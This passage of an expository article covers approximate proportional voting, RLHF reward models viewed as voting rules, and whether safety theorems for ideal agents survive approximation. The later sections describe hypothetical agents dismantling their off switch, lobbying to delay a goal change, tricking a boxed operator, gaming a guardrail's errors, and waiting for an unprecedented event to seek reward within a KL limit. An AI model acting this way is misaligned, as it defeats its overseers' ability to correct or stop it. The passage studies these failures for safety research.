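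3. There must then be a member whose removal lowers the score by at most (n − n/k)/k = n/k − n/k².
4. Replacing that member with c raises the score by at least n/k².

Therefore, if no single swap gains n/k² or more, the committee can't leave out such a group. The proof for EJR is similar. If every voter in a group that deserves ℓ seats approves fewer than ℓ committee members, some candidate they all approve has no seat. That candidate is worth at least 1/ℓ to each of at least ℓ × n/k voters, so at least n/k in total. A group member who approves both the incoming and the outgoing candidate loses nothing in a swap, and accounting for this again shows that some swap gains at least n/k².

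With n voters and k seats, the search is fast because the score can't exceed n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) and every swap adds at least n/k². For ten seats, the search makes at most 292 swaps, however many people vote.

The swap condition can also certify committees chosen by other means. Deciding whether a committee satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, so a violation has a short certificate, but compliance may not. Testing every swap takes polynomial time, and with ten seats and 50 candidates there are only 400 swaps. If no swap raises the score by at least n/k², the committee satisfies EJR. If some swap does, the committee may still satisfy EJR, and local search can replace it with a committee that is guaranteed to.

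In *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting*, Kraiczy and Elkind (2024) point out a drawback of the threshold. Take the earlier election with groups of 60 and 30, but suppose four voters leave the larger group and two leave the smaller one to vote for themselves. Exact PAV still gives the smaller group a seat. But if local search starts with the larger group holding all three seats, it stops immediately, because the best swap gains only 28 − 56/3, or about 9.3 points, and the threshold is 90/9 = 10. This doesn't violate EJR, because a group needs 30 voters to deserve a seat and the smaller group now has 28. The approximation therefore keeps EJR but loses some of what made PAV seem fair. Lowering the threshold would fix this example, but Kraiczy and Elkind prove that a search that accepts any improving swap can take more than polynomially many steps if it chooses swaps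 in a fixed order.

A better score guarantee could not have replaced the swap condition. In 2020 Szymon Dudycz and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees about 79% of the best PAV score, and proved that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. Peters, Vaish and Yadav show in *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) that this algorithm can violate JR, and that local search guarantees only two-thirds of the best score, even with a much smaller threshold of 1/(2k²).

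| Method | Guaranteed share of the best score | Guarantee for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exact PAV (NP-hard) | 100% | EJR |
| Greedy | 63% | Not even JR |
| Reverse greedy | None | Not even JR |
| Dudycz and colleagues | 79% | Not even JR |
| Local search with threshold 1/(2k²) | 67% | EJR |
| Peters and colleagues | 79% | EJR |

The algorithm in the last row combines both approaches. It first solves an easier problem in which candidates can hold fractions of a seat, then rounds the fractions to get a committee with 79% of the best score. It then runs local search from that committee. The swaps can only raise the score, so the final committee keeps the 79% guarantee and gains the one from local search. Local search repairs the committee in the same way that swapping neighbours repairs an approximate Kemeny ranking.

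### Finding the premise that uses optimality

For any theorem about an optimum, including theorems about ideal agents, these cases suggest finding the step in the proof that uses exact optimality and asking whether a weaker premise would be enough. For EJR, the proof only compares the best committee with committees that differ from it by one member, and it leaves a margin of n/k². When a weaker premise is enough, a designer can require an algorithm to meet it directly.

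Exact proportional approval voting (PAV) always selects a Pareto optimal committee, but Peters and colleagues show that local search may not. A committee is Pareto optimal if no other committee gives every voter at least as many approved members and some voter more. Any such alternative would have a higher PAV score, so exact PAV would not select the original committee. Local search checks only single swaps, so it can miss an alternative that replaces every member. No known polynomial-time algorithm always finds a committee that satisfies both extended justified representation (EJR) and Pareto optimality.

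However, when a proof fails the test, the property may still hold for another reason. Peters and colleagues prove that local search with the n/k² threshold never returns a committee if some alternative would give every voter more approved members. Suppose such an alternative differs from the committee in r members. The r² possible swaps of an outgoing member for an incoming one raise the score by at least n/(rk) on average. Since r is at most k, some swap gains at least n/k², so the search would not have stopped. Showing that an approximation loses a property therefore requires a counterexample, not just a gap in the old proof.

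Young and Levenglick's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time substitute for the Kemeny rule lacks at least one of neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet property, however close its score is to the optimum. An approximate Kemeny rule can lose consistency, for example, by choosing the same ranking in two electorates and a different, equally acceptable ranking when they vote together.

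## How AI training combines people's preferences

Many language models learn from people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, then train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Annotators often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule.

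### Reward models and Borda's rule

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) report in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that reward models typically rely on the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that people choose answer a over answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and if a's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%.

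Fitting means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable. If every answer can have its own reward, this is computationally easy. The error has no local minimum worse than the best fit, so a program can reach the best fit by improving the rewards step by step. Neural networks lack this guarantee, but developers routinely train them on the same objective.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, if all pairs of answers come up equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda count, which orders them by average win rate. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, since otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit. Answers with higher rewards have higher predicted average win rates, so they also have higher actual ones.

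Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers ABC and the other 40 rank them BCA.

| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that only 42% of people would choose A over B, although 60% do. Without C in the data, A would have come first, so a developer can change which of two answers wins by adding a third. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also manipulate the result. Here, the 60 people who prefer A to B could make A win by falsely ranking B below C.

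The disagreement can also be between standards of judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. The fitting procedure combines these two standards in the same way it combines different people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

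### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

Borda's rule never ranks an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. But a reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it calculates rewards from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They consider two axioms:

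- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers a to b, then a gets a higher reward than b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, the rewards give that ranking.

They prove that fitting a linear reward can violate both axioms under the Bradley–Terry objective and a broad class of other convex objectives. In a small variant of their counterexample, three quarters of annotators like detail and care twice as much about warmth, while the rest dislike detail and are indifferent to warmth.

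| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to 75% | Value to 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1.40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.55 and warmth only 0.29, so D gets a lower reward than C. The weights mainly reflect the comparisons with A and B, where the answers differ a lot. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely affects the fit.

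Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Large rewards are penalized when annotators disagree, and comparisons between very different answers use up most of the budget. They apply the result to training in which the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In such training, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another could get a higher reward.

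Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 answers, so flexibility at least makes the failure harder to construct. Better data can also help. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount, then under suitable assumptions a linear reward respects unanimous preferences, even about answers outside the training data, though it can still violate majority consistency.

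Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. Of the remaining answers that can take the next place, it chooses the one with the most pairwise majority victories. An answer can take a place only if some set of weights produces the ranking so far with that answer added, and respects every unanimous preference. A linear program can check this quickly, and the procedure needs at most on the order of m² checks for m answers. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each annotator's own ranking.

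### Distortion and Nash learning

A choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about other things than a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the high-income students slightly but does serious harm to the students who need it.

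*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In the paper's model, each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on those utilities multiplied by a number β. With a higher β, users more reliably choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time.

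If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. At β = 5 this is about 2.53. To see why, suppose that 9.2% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so people choose each answer half the time in every pairing. A has an average utility of 0.092 and the other answers have 0.036, but the comparisons look like coin flips. No amount of computation can identify A from them.

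The method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) achieves the best possible guarantee. It replaces the reward model with a model that takes two answers and predicts how many people would choose one over the other. It then looks for a policy (a probability for each answer) whose answers people choose at least half the time over those of any other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, each scored by how often people choose its answers over the other's.

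If there is a Condorcet winner, such as A in the example with 100 annotators, the policy always gives that answer. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, it gives each answer a third of the time, like a good player of rock–paper–scissors. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the training objective still leads to this rule when people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

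With a short list of answers, a linear program can find the equilibrium in polynomial time. The rule avoids the Kemeny rule's difficulty because it randomises over a majority cycle instead of searching for the best way to break it. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Munos and colleagues use a form of self-play. Each step of their algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that people prefer to answers from a blend of the current and original policies. After T steps, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original policy. At τ = 0.1, about 80,000 steps guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01.

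This bound assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer separately, but neural networks don't work that way. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for a more realistic kind of policy. It also suggests that simple self-play may be unstable and proposes a more stable version. In a text summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, another language model chose the summaries from the best version of their method over those from an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. They don't claim that their method is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

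Gölz and colleagues compare the methods with and without a limit on how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. For large β, their bounds on distortion are roughly:

| Method | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | between β and order of β² | at least exponential in β |

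RLHF does much worse with the limit because the answers being compared may not be the ones the original model usually gives. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C that the original model almost never gives. The rewards for A and B then depend mostly on how each fares against C, so the worse of the two may get the higher reward. The limit prevents training from making C common enough to matter, so training has to choose between A and B using those rewards. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, RLHF's distortion has no bound, even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues warn that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices, have a similar weakness.

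### Choosing among all possible texts

In generative social choice, the alternatives are all possible texts. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) studies how to summarise the opinions of n people in k statements that represent them proportionally. It assumes that a program can make two kinds of queries. A discriminative query predicts how highly a person would rate a statement. A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement that maximises the r-th highest rating in the group.

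The goal, balanced justified representation, adapts justified representation from committee elections. When k statements represent n people, each statement must represent about n/k of them. In addition, for any rating level θ, no group of n/k people may all rate their assigned statements below θ if they would all rate some other statement at θ or higher. A simple procedure achieves this with k generative queries. It finds the statement and group of n/k people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible, assigns the group to that statement, removes them and repeats with the remaining people.

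Suppose this procedure left such a group unsatisfied. When it assigned a statement to the first member of the group, all the others were still available, so the query could have returned the text they all rate at θ or higher. Everyone assigned to the statement it did return, including that first member, must therefore rate that statement at θ or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof relies on exact answers to queries that may cover everyone, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query covers at most an eighth of the people, any method needs at least (2/k) × e^(n/(12k)) queries in the worst case, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements. For 3,000 people and five statements, that is about 2 × 10²¹ queries. Their proof uses contrived preferences in which almost any small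 group has a text that only its members like. If opinions have a simpler structure, such as positions in a three-dimensional space, random samples whose size doesn't depend on n are enough.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on views about abortion, using GPT-4o for the queries. Its predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. The method condensed the views of 100 US residents into five statements. A second sample of 100 people each rated the statement assigned to them, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given group but poor at finding a group that could agree, so the researchers used clustering for that step, which isn't guaranteed to find the best group.

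Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the guarantee to imperfect queries and to statements of different lengths. Suppose every predicted rating is within b of the truth, and each generated statement has at least a fraction γ of the support the best one would have. The guarantee then covers a group only if it is 1/γ times the normal size and its members would all rate some other text more than 2b above their own statements. With b = 1 and γ = 0.8, the group must be 25% larger and the gap must exceed two points. Further terms cover errors in length and level of support. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the rating part of this guarantee, and that the size part is close to optimal.

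The bound b has to hold for every person and every statement, so an average error of 0.93 doesn't establish it. If even one prediction on a scale from 0 to 6 could be off by three points, the required gap would exceed the whole scale and the guarantee would rule nothing out. But in simulations with random errors, the algorithms did much better than the guarantee. Boehmer and colleagues also tested a practical version on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled revealed a group without fair representation, compared with 13% to 68% for simpler methods. These figures depend on ratings that GPT-4o predicted, not on people's own ratings.

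### Whether computation is the main limit

A developer who mainly wants to respect unanimous preferences and Condorcet winners can do both in polynomial time, using Ge and colleagues' rule or, for a short list of answers, maximal lotteries. For developers who want a ranking with neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet property, Young and Levenglick's theorem supports the conclusion that avoiding intractability means giving up good properties.

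Even the Kemeny rule is easy to compute when there are few answers to rank. Nasipuri and colleagues use data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation. In this data, five people rank four statements on each question, so there are only 24 possible rankings to check.

The problem becomes computationally hard again when a single linear reward has to match majority preferences on many questions at once. Nasipuri and colleagues first remove majority cycles, using a fast approximation to the feedback arc set problem behind the Kemeny rule. Finding the reward weights that reverse the fewest remaining preferences is an integer program that they can't solve efficiently, so they solve a linear relaxation. On 500 questions, their weights reversed 1.4% of the unanimous and majority preferences, while a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 17.5%. These figures measure fit to the training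 rankings, not performance on new answers, but they suggest that the usual objective causes far more reversals here than intractability does.

Unlimited computation would leave other problems unsolved. Ge and colleagues show that if we restrict the Kemeny rule to rankings that a linear reward can produce, even the exact optimum can violate a unanimous preference, which the ordinary Kemeny rule never does. Arrow's theorem also holds regardless of computing power, and the example in which C decides whether A or B wins illustrates one consequence. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound comes from missing information. Asking each user for several comparisons might reveal a minority with strong preferences, but only if the rule takes into account which choices came from the same person. The lower bound still applies to any rule that gives little probability to an answer that a majority ranks below each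 alternative, as both Borda's rule and maximal lotteries do.

Data, disagreement and the choice of features seem to matter more than computation for reward models. Computation matters more in generative social choice, because finding a text that a large group would support is a difficult search. A better search strengthens the guarantee of fair representation by extending it to smaller groups.

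## Whether safety theorems for ideal agents survive approximation

A safety theorem is a proof that a mathematically defined agent behaves safely, in a stated sense and under stated assumptions. Many of these theorems concern agents that no computer can run. Whether an approximation of such an agent keeps the safety property depends on where the proof requires the agent to be exact, as is also the case with fairness axioms for committees.

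### What near-optimality guarantees

Suppose an agent has to choose an action, and the best expected value it can achieve from this point is V. One of its options is forbidden, such as disabling its off switch. Suppose also that every policy that certainly takes this option has a value of at most V − δ, so the forbidden act loses at least δ however well the agent behaves afterwards. A policy that takes the option with probability p then has a value of at most

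p × (V − δ) + (1 − p) × V = V − pδ

An ε-optimal policy has value at least V − ε, so pδ ≤ ε, and p is at most ε/δ. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the agent takes the forbidden option at most 1% of the time. No better bound is possible in general, because an agent loses exactly 0.001 if it takes a forbidden option that lowers the value by exactly 0.1 with probability 1% and otherwise acts optimally.

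The bound applies to a choice the agent faces now. If the discount is 1% per step, a loss of 0.1 in 500 steps' time counts as only about 0.0007 today. An agent that is within 0.001 of the best value today could therefore plan to do the forbidden act with certainty 500 steps from now. An agent that is ε-optimal at every step avoids this problem, but small probabilities of doing the forbidden act can still add up over many steps.

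The bound also requires ε and δ to refer to the same probabilities. If an agent's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most η, the policy it ranks first can be up to 2η below the best, so ε is 2η. This requires the estimates to be accurate to within η even for policies the agent has never tried, including the dangerous ones.

If δ is no larger than ε, an ε-optimal agent may do the forbidden act every time. If δ is zero, even an exactly optimal agent may do it. If the act increases the agent's expected reward, as seizing control of the reward signal might, better optimisation makes the agent more likely to do it. Several of the best-known safety theorems are about agents designed to be indifferent to being switched off or corrected. For these agents δ is zero, so near-optimality does not determine whether the theorems survive approximation.

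### Safe interruptibility

People who interrupt a learning agent can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example that we can picture as two rooms. The agent can stay in the first room and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second and earn 1 per step, including for the move. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's, so staying in the first room is worth 1.8 and moving to the second is worth 2. If a person interrupts the agent at least half the time when it is in the second room, and sends it back without a reward, moving there is worth at most 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of its task will then stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

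*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a designer can make any policy interruptible by overriding its actions. It is harder to stop the overrides from distorting what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

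Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. It keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. After the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where γ is the discount factor. This target uses the best next action, even if an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. Interruptions therefore affect how often the algorithm updates each entry, but not the value to which the entry converges. In the example, the estimated value of moving to the second room still converges to 2. This is called off-policy learning, because the agent learns about one policy while following another.

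Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but that a small change makes it safely interruptible. In the changed version, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The theorem for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. To explore this way, the agent must sometimes ignore the button. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the probability of ignoring a press is 1% after 10,000 visits to a state, and it keeps falling.

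The result is less certain to hold for neural networks. They use the same parameters for many states, so when interruptions change the states a network trains on, its estimates for other states can change too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in language-model training, are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm of this kind has an easy fix.

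"Safely Interruptible Agents" also gives a result for universal agents. AIXI is unsuitable because it may never come close to optimal behaviour, so the paper uses another uncomputable agent. This agent goes through a list of computable environments, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. The paper proves that it is safely interruptible, in an average sense, in every deterministic computable environment. But at step t the agent may ignore the button with probability 1/log(t + 1), which is about 7% after a million steps and falls to 1% only after about 3 × 10⁴³. The computable algorithm therefore has the more useful guarantee, though for a much smaller class of environments.

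*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) points out that Orseau and Armstrong study when interruptions leave learning undisturbed, not when an agent will let people switch it off. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to protect its off switch and may take it apart if it contains useful spare parts.

### Compensation for a change of goals

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, makes an agent indifferent to changes in its goals by compensating it for them. When people upload a new reward function at a terminal, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the difference between the reward it expected under the old function and the reward it expects under the new one. Holtman proves that, in every Markov decision process where the terminal works correctly, the agent always acts as if its current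 reward function will never change.

Holtman's example is a factory agent that can make ten petrol cars per step, each worth 2 to it. After six steps, people plan to upload a reward function that penalises petrol cars and values electric ones at 1 each. The agent can also make nine petrol cars and use the rest of its resources to lobby for a delay. If we ignore discounting, an agent without compensation gains 20 − 10 = 10 from each step of delay and gives up one car, worth 2, to lobby. It therefore lobbies whenever one attempt delays the upload by more than a fifth of a step. An agent with exact compensation gains nothing from a delay, so it never lobbies, however effective lobbying is.

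If the compensation covers only 96% of the loss, each step of delay is worth 0.4 to the agent, and lobbying is worthwhile if one attempt delays the upload by more than five steps. Approximate compensation therefore works only while the error is smaller than the reward the agent gives up by manipulating, which plays the role of δ here. An inaccurate model of the world matters less, because the proof covers all transition probabilities. The agent keeps the property even with a wrong model, as long as it represents the terminal correctly and computes its plan and the compensation exactly from that model.

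### The off switch in assistance games

In an assistance game, an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what they value, and learns from their behaviour. This uncertainty can give it a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the system instead lets the person decide, and they switch it off exactly when the action would do harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

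Ignoring the user therefore loses 4, so the ε/δ bound applies, and a system within 0.04 of the optimum ignores the user at most 1% of the time. But this loss shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If it is 99.9% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.98 and deferring is worth 9.99. Ignoring the user then loses only 0.01, so a system within 0.04 of the optimum could ignore the user every time.

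The argument also assumes that the system reasons correctly from the right model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) restates the general theorem that a system's departures from a person's recommendations do no harm on average if its beliefs about the person's values are correct. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows the risky option's true value and can give orders. The system has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign, making it believe the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

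A faulty system takes the risky option whatever the person orders, because it believes it is better in both cases. In 5% of games this does 50 units of damage, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the system treats the command as evidence about the person's values, and no such evidence can make shutting down look better than continuing.

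If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey shows that compensating the system for being shut down is also fragile. The system lets people switch it off if avoiding the button is slightly worse for it, but not if avoiding the button is slightly better.

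According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether treating shutdown as evidence is desirable or a flaw. Doing so is reasonable for a system whose model is correct, since people sometimes give bad orders, but people most need an off switch when the model is wrong. Carey adds that reasoning over all possible worlds and values might avoid such errors but is intractable, so designers would have to rely on approximations free of the relevant mistakes.

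### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent meant to avoid dangers that its designers can't specify. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over those models. It can also let a mentor choose an action, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than it would. The agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

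The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a sufficiently fast program can recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor chooses, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof uses a second environment, with prior weight c × w, that behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives rewards of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two environments, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is high enough, the second environment remains on the agent's list, and any action that is certain to cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

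For example, if w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. A more complex world requires a higher β, although Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a period first could increase w. The theorem also covers beneficial events, so an extremely pessimistic agent would avoid unprecedented improvements as well as unprecedented disasters.

Approximate planning weakens this guarantee only slightly. If the best worst-case value is 0.2, a plan within 0.1 of it can't begin with an action whose worst-case value is 0. When the best worst-case value is smaller than the planning error, a designer can make the agent ask the mentor.

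Approximate beliefs are more dangerous. If the approximation drops the environment in which rewards stop after E, the proof no longer protects against E. A designer might replace the list with ten neural networks trained on the same data, but there may be no event after which any of them predicts that rewards stop. Including too many environments, however, only makes the agent more cautious. An approximation can therefore keep the safety property if it errs only by including too many, though the agent will ask the mentor more questions.

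### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. They compare the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The committee's most pessimistic forecast of harm is always at least as high as that member's, whereas a majority vote might overrule that member.

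Their guardrail keeps every theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest that any of these theories predicts. If α is less than q times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − q, the guardrail does not underestimate the true probability of harm for any action at any time.

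They tested this on a game with ten slot machines in which a reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely settings for the rewards, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, the agent earned more, but the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The guarantee was therefore hard to use even in a problem small enough for the guardrail to consider every theory.

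If each theory's prediction of harm is off by at most 0.02, adding 0.02 to the result restores the bound. If the approximation leaves out the true theory, no such correction exists. Bengio and colleagues expect that finding the right set of theories will be much harder than approximating their probabilities, and they list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that searches through 100,000 harmful actions will find about 100 that the guardrail approves, and can choose the one with the highest reward. The error bound therefore has to hold for the actions the agent selects, not just on average.

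### A boxed agent with a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises reward only within the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent has no reason to seek power outside the room, because its rewards for the episode are fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world.

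BoMAI still has to believe this. It could instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this model can fit the data as well as the correct one. But under it, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number.

To favour the correct model, BoMAI's prior multiplies a model's weight by a number b < 1 for every cell of memory it uses during an episode. If b is 1/2, a model that uses 30 more cells than another has about a billionth of the weight. Modelling both the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. The theorem is that, as b approaches zero, so does the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to models in which its actions affect its rewards through the outside world.

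The proof assumes that sufficiently accurate models of this dangerous kind always need more memory than the true one. As indirect evidence, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter report that among above-median agents on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. The proof also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and that BoMAI finds the single most probable model exactly. Cohen and colleagues describe the algorithm as "wildly intractable".

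A practical learning program doesn't search all models or choose the one that needs the least memory, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Strengthening the penalty can also slow learning. With b = 1/2, each cell a model uses adds one bit to the evidence it needs, so a true model that needs a million cells may require about a million bits of evidence to overtake a tiny one. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and the paper offers only an informal argument about how BoMAI behaves before then.

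The sealed room and the short horizon are easier to reproduce. They give any agent that maximises reward within the episode and understands how the room works one less reason to seek power. But training a system on short episodes doesn't prove that it has learned this goal. Since the agent is indifferent to the outside world, δ is also zero for harmful side effects, so near-optimality doesn't prevent them.

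### Staying close to an imitation of people

A language model learns to imitate people by predicting human text, and limiting how far reinforcement learning can move it from its original behaviour keeps it close to that imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study whether such a limit keeps a more capable agent safe. The distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an act probability q, an agent that is certain to do it has a divergence of log₂(1/q) bits, so an act with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ uses 50 bits of the allowed divergence.

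If the original model perfectly copied people who never do the act, q would be zero and the divergence would be infinite, so any finite limit would rule out the act. But an imitator that learns from examples can't be certain what people would do in a new situation, so it has to give many acts some probability.

This problem remains even when the imitation is accurate. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator assigns it a probability of 0.5%. The divergence of people's behaviour from the imitator's is only about 0.007 bits. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly, and so has zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from people.

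A theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows how an agent can exploit this uncertainty. For an ideal Bayesian imitator with a universal prior, every hypothesis about how people behave has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, then predicts behaviour that earns almost the maximum reward. Describing the counterpart takes D additional bits, which specify the reward, the event and a number used to find the policy. Data from before E cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, so the imitator gives at least about 2^(−D) of its weight to hypotheses that predict reward-seeking after E.

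An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward from then on, with a total divergence of about D bits. If D is 300, this is well within the limit for an agent that writes a million tokens with an allowance of 0.001 bits per token, or 1,000 bits in total. More training data makes earlier events familiar but hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

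Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent, with a penalty for diverging from an imitator, which was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The imitator rarely gave simple behaviours very low probability, and the agent exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the part of the argument about uncertain imitators, but it doesn't establish that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in practice.

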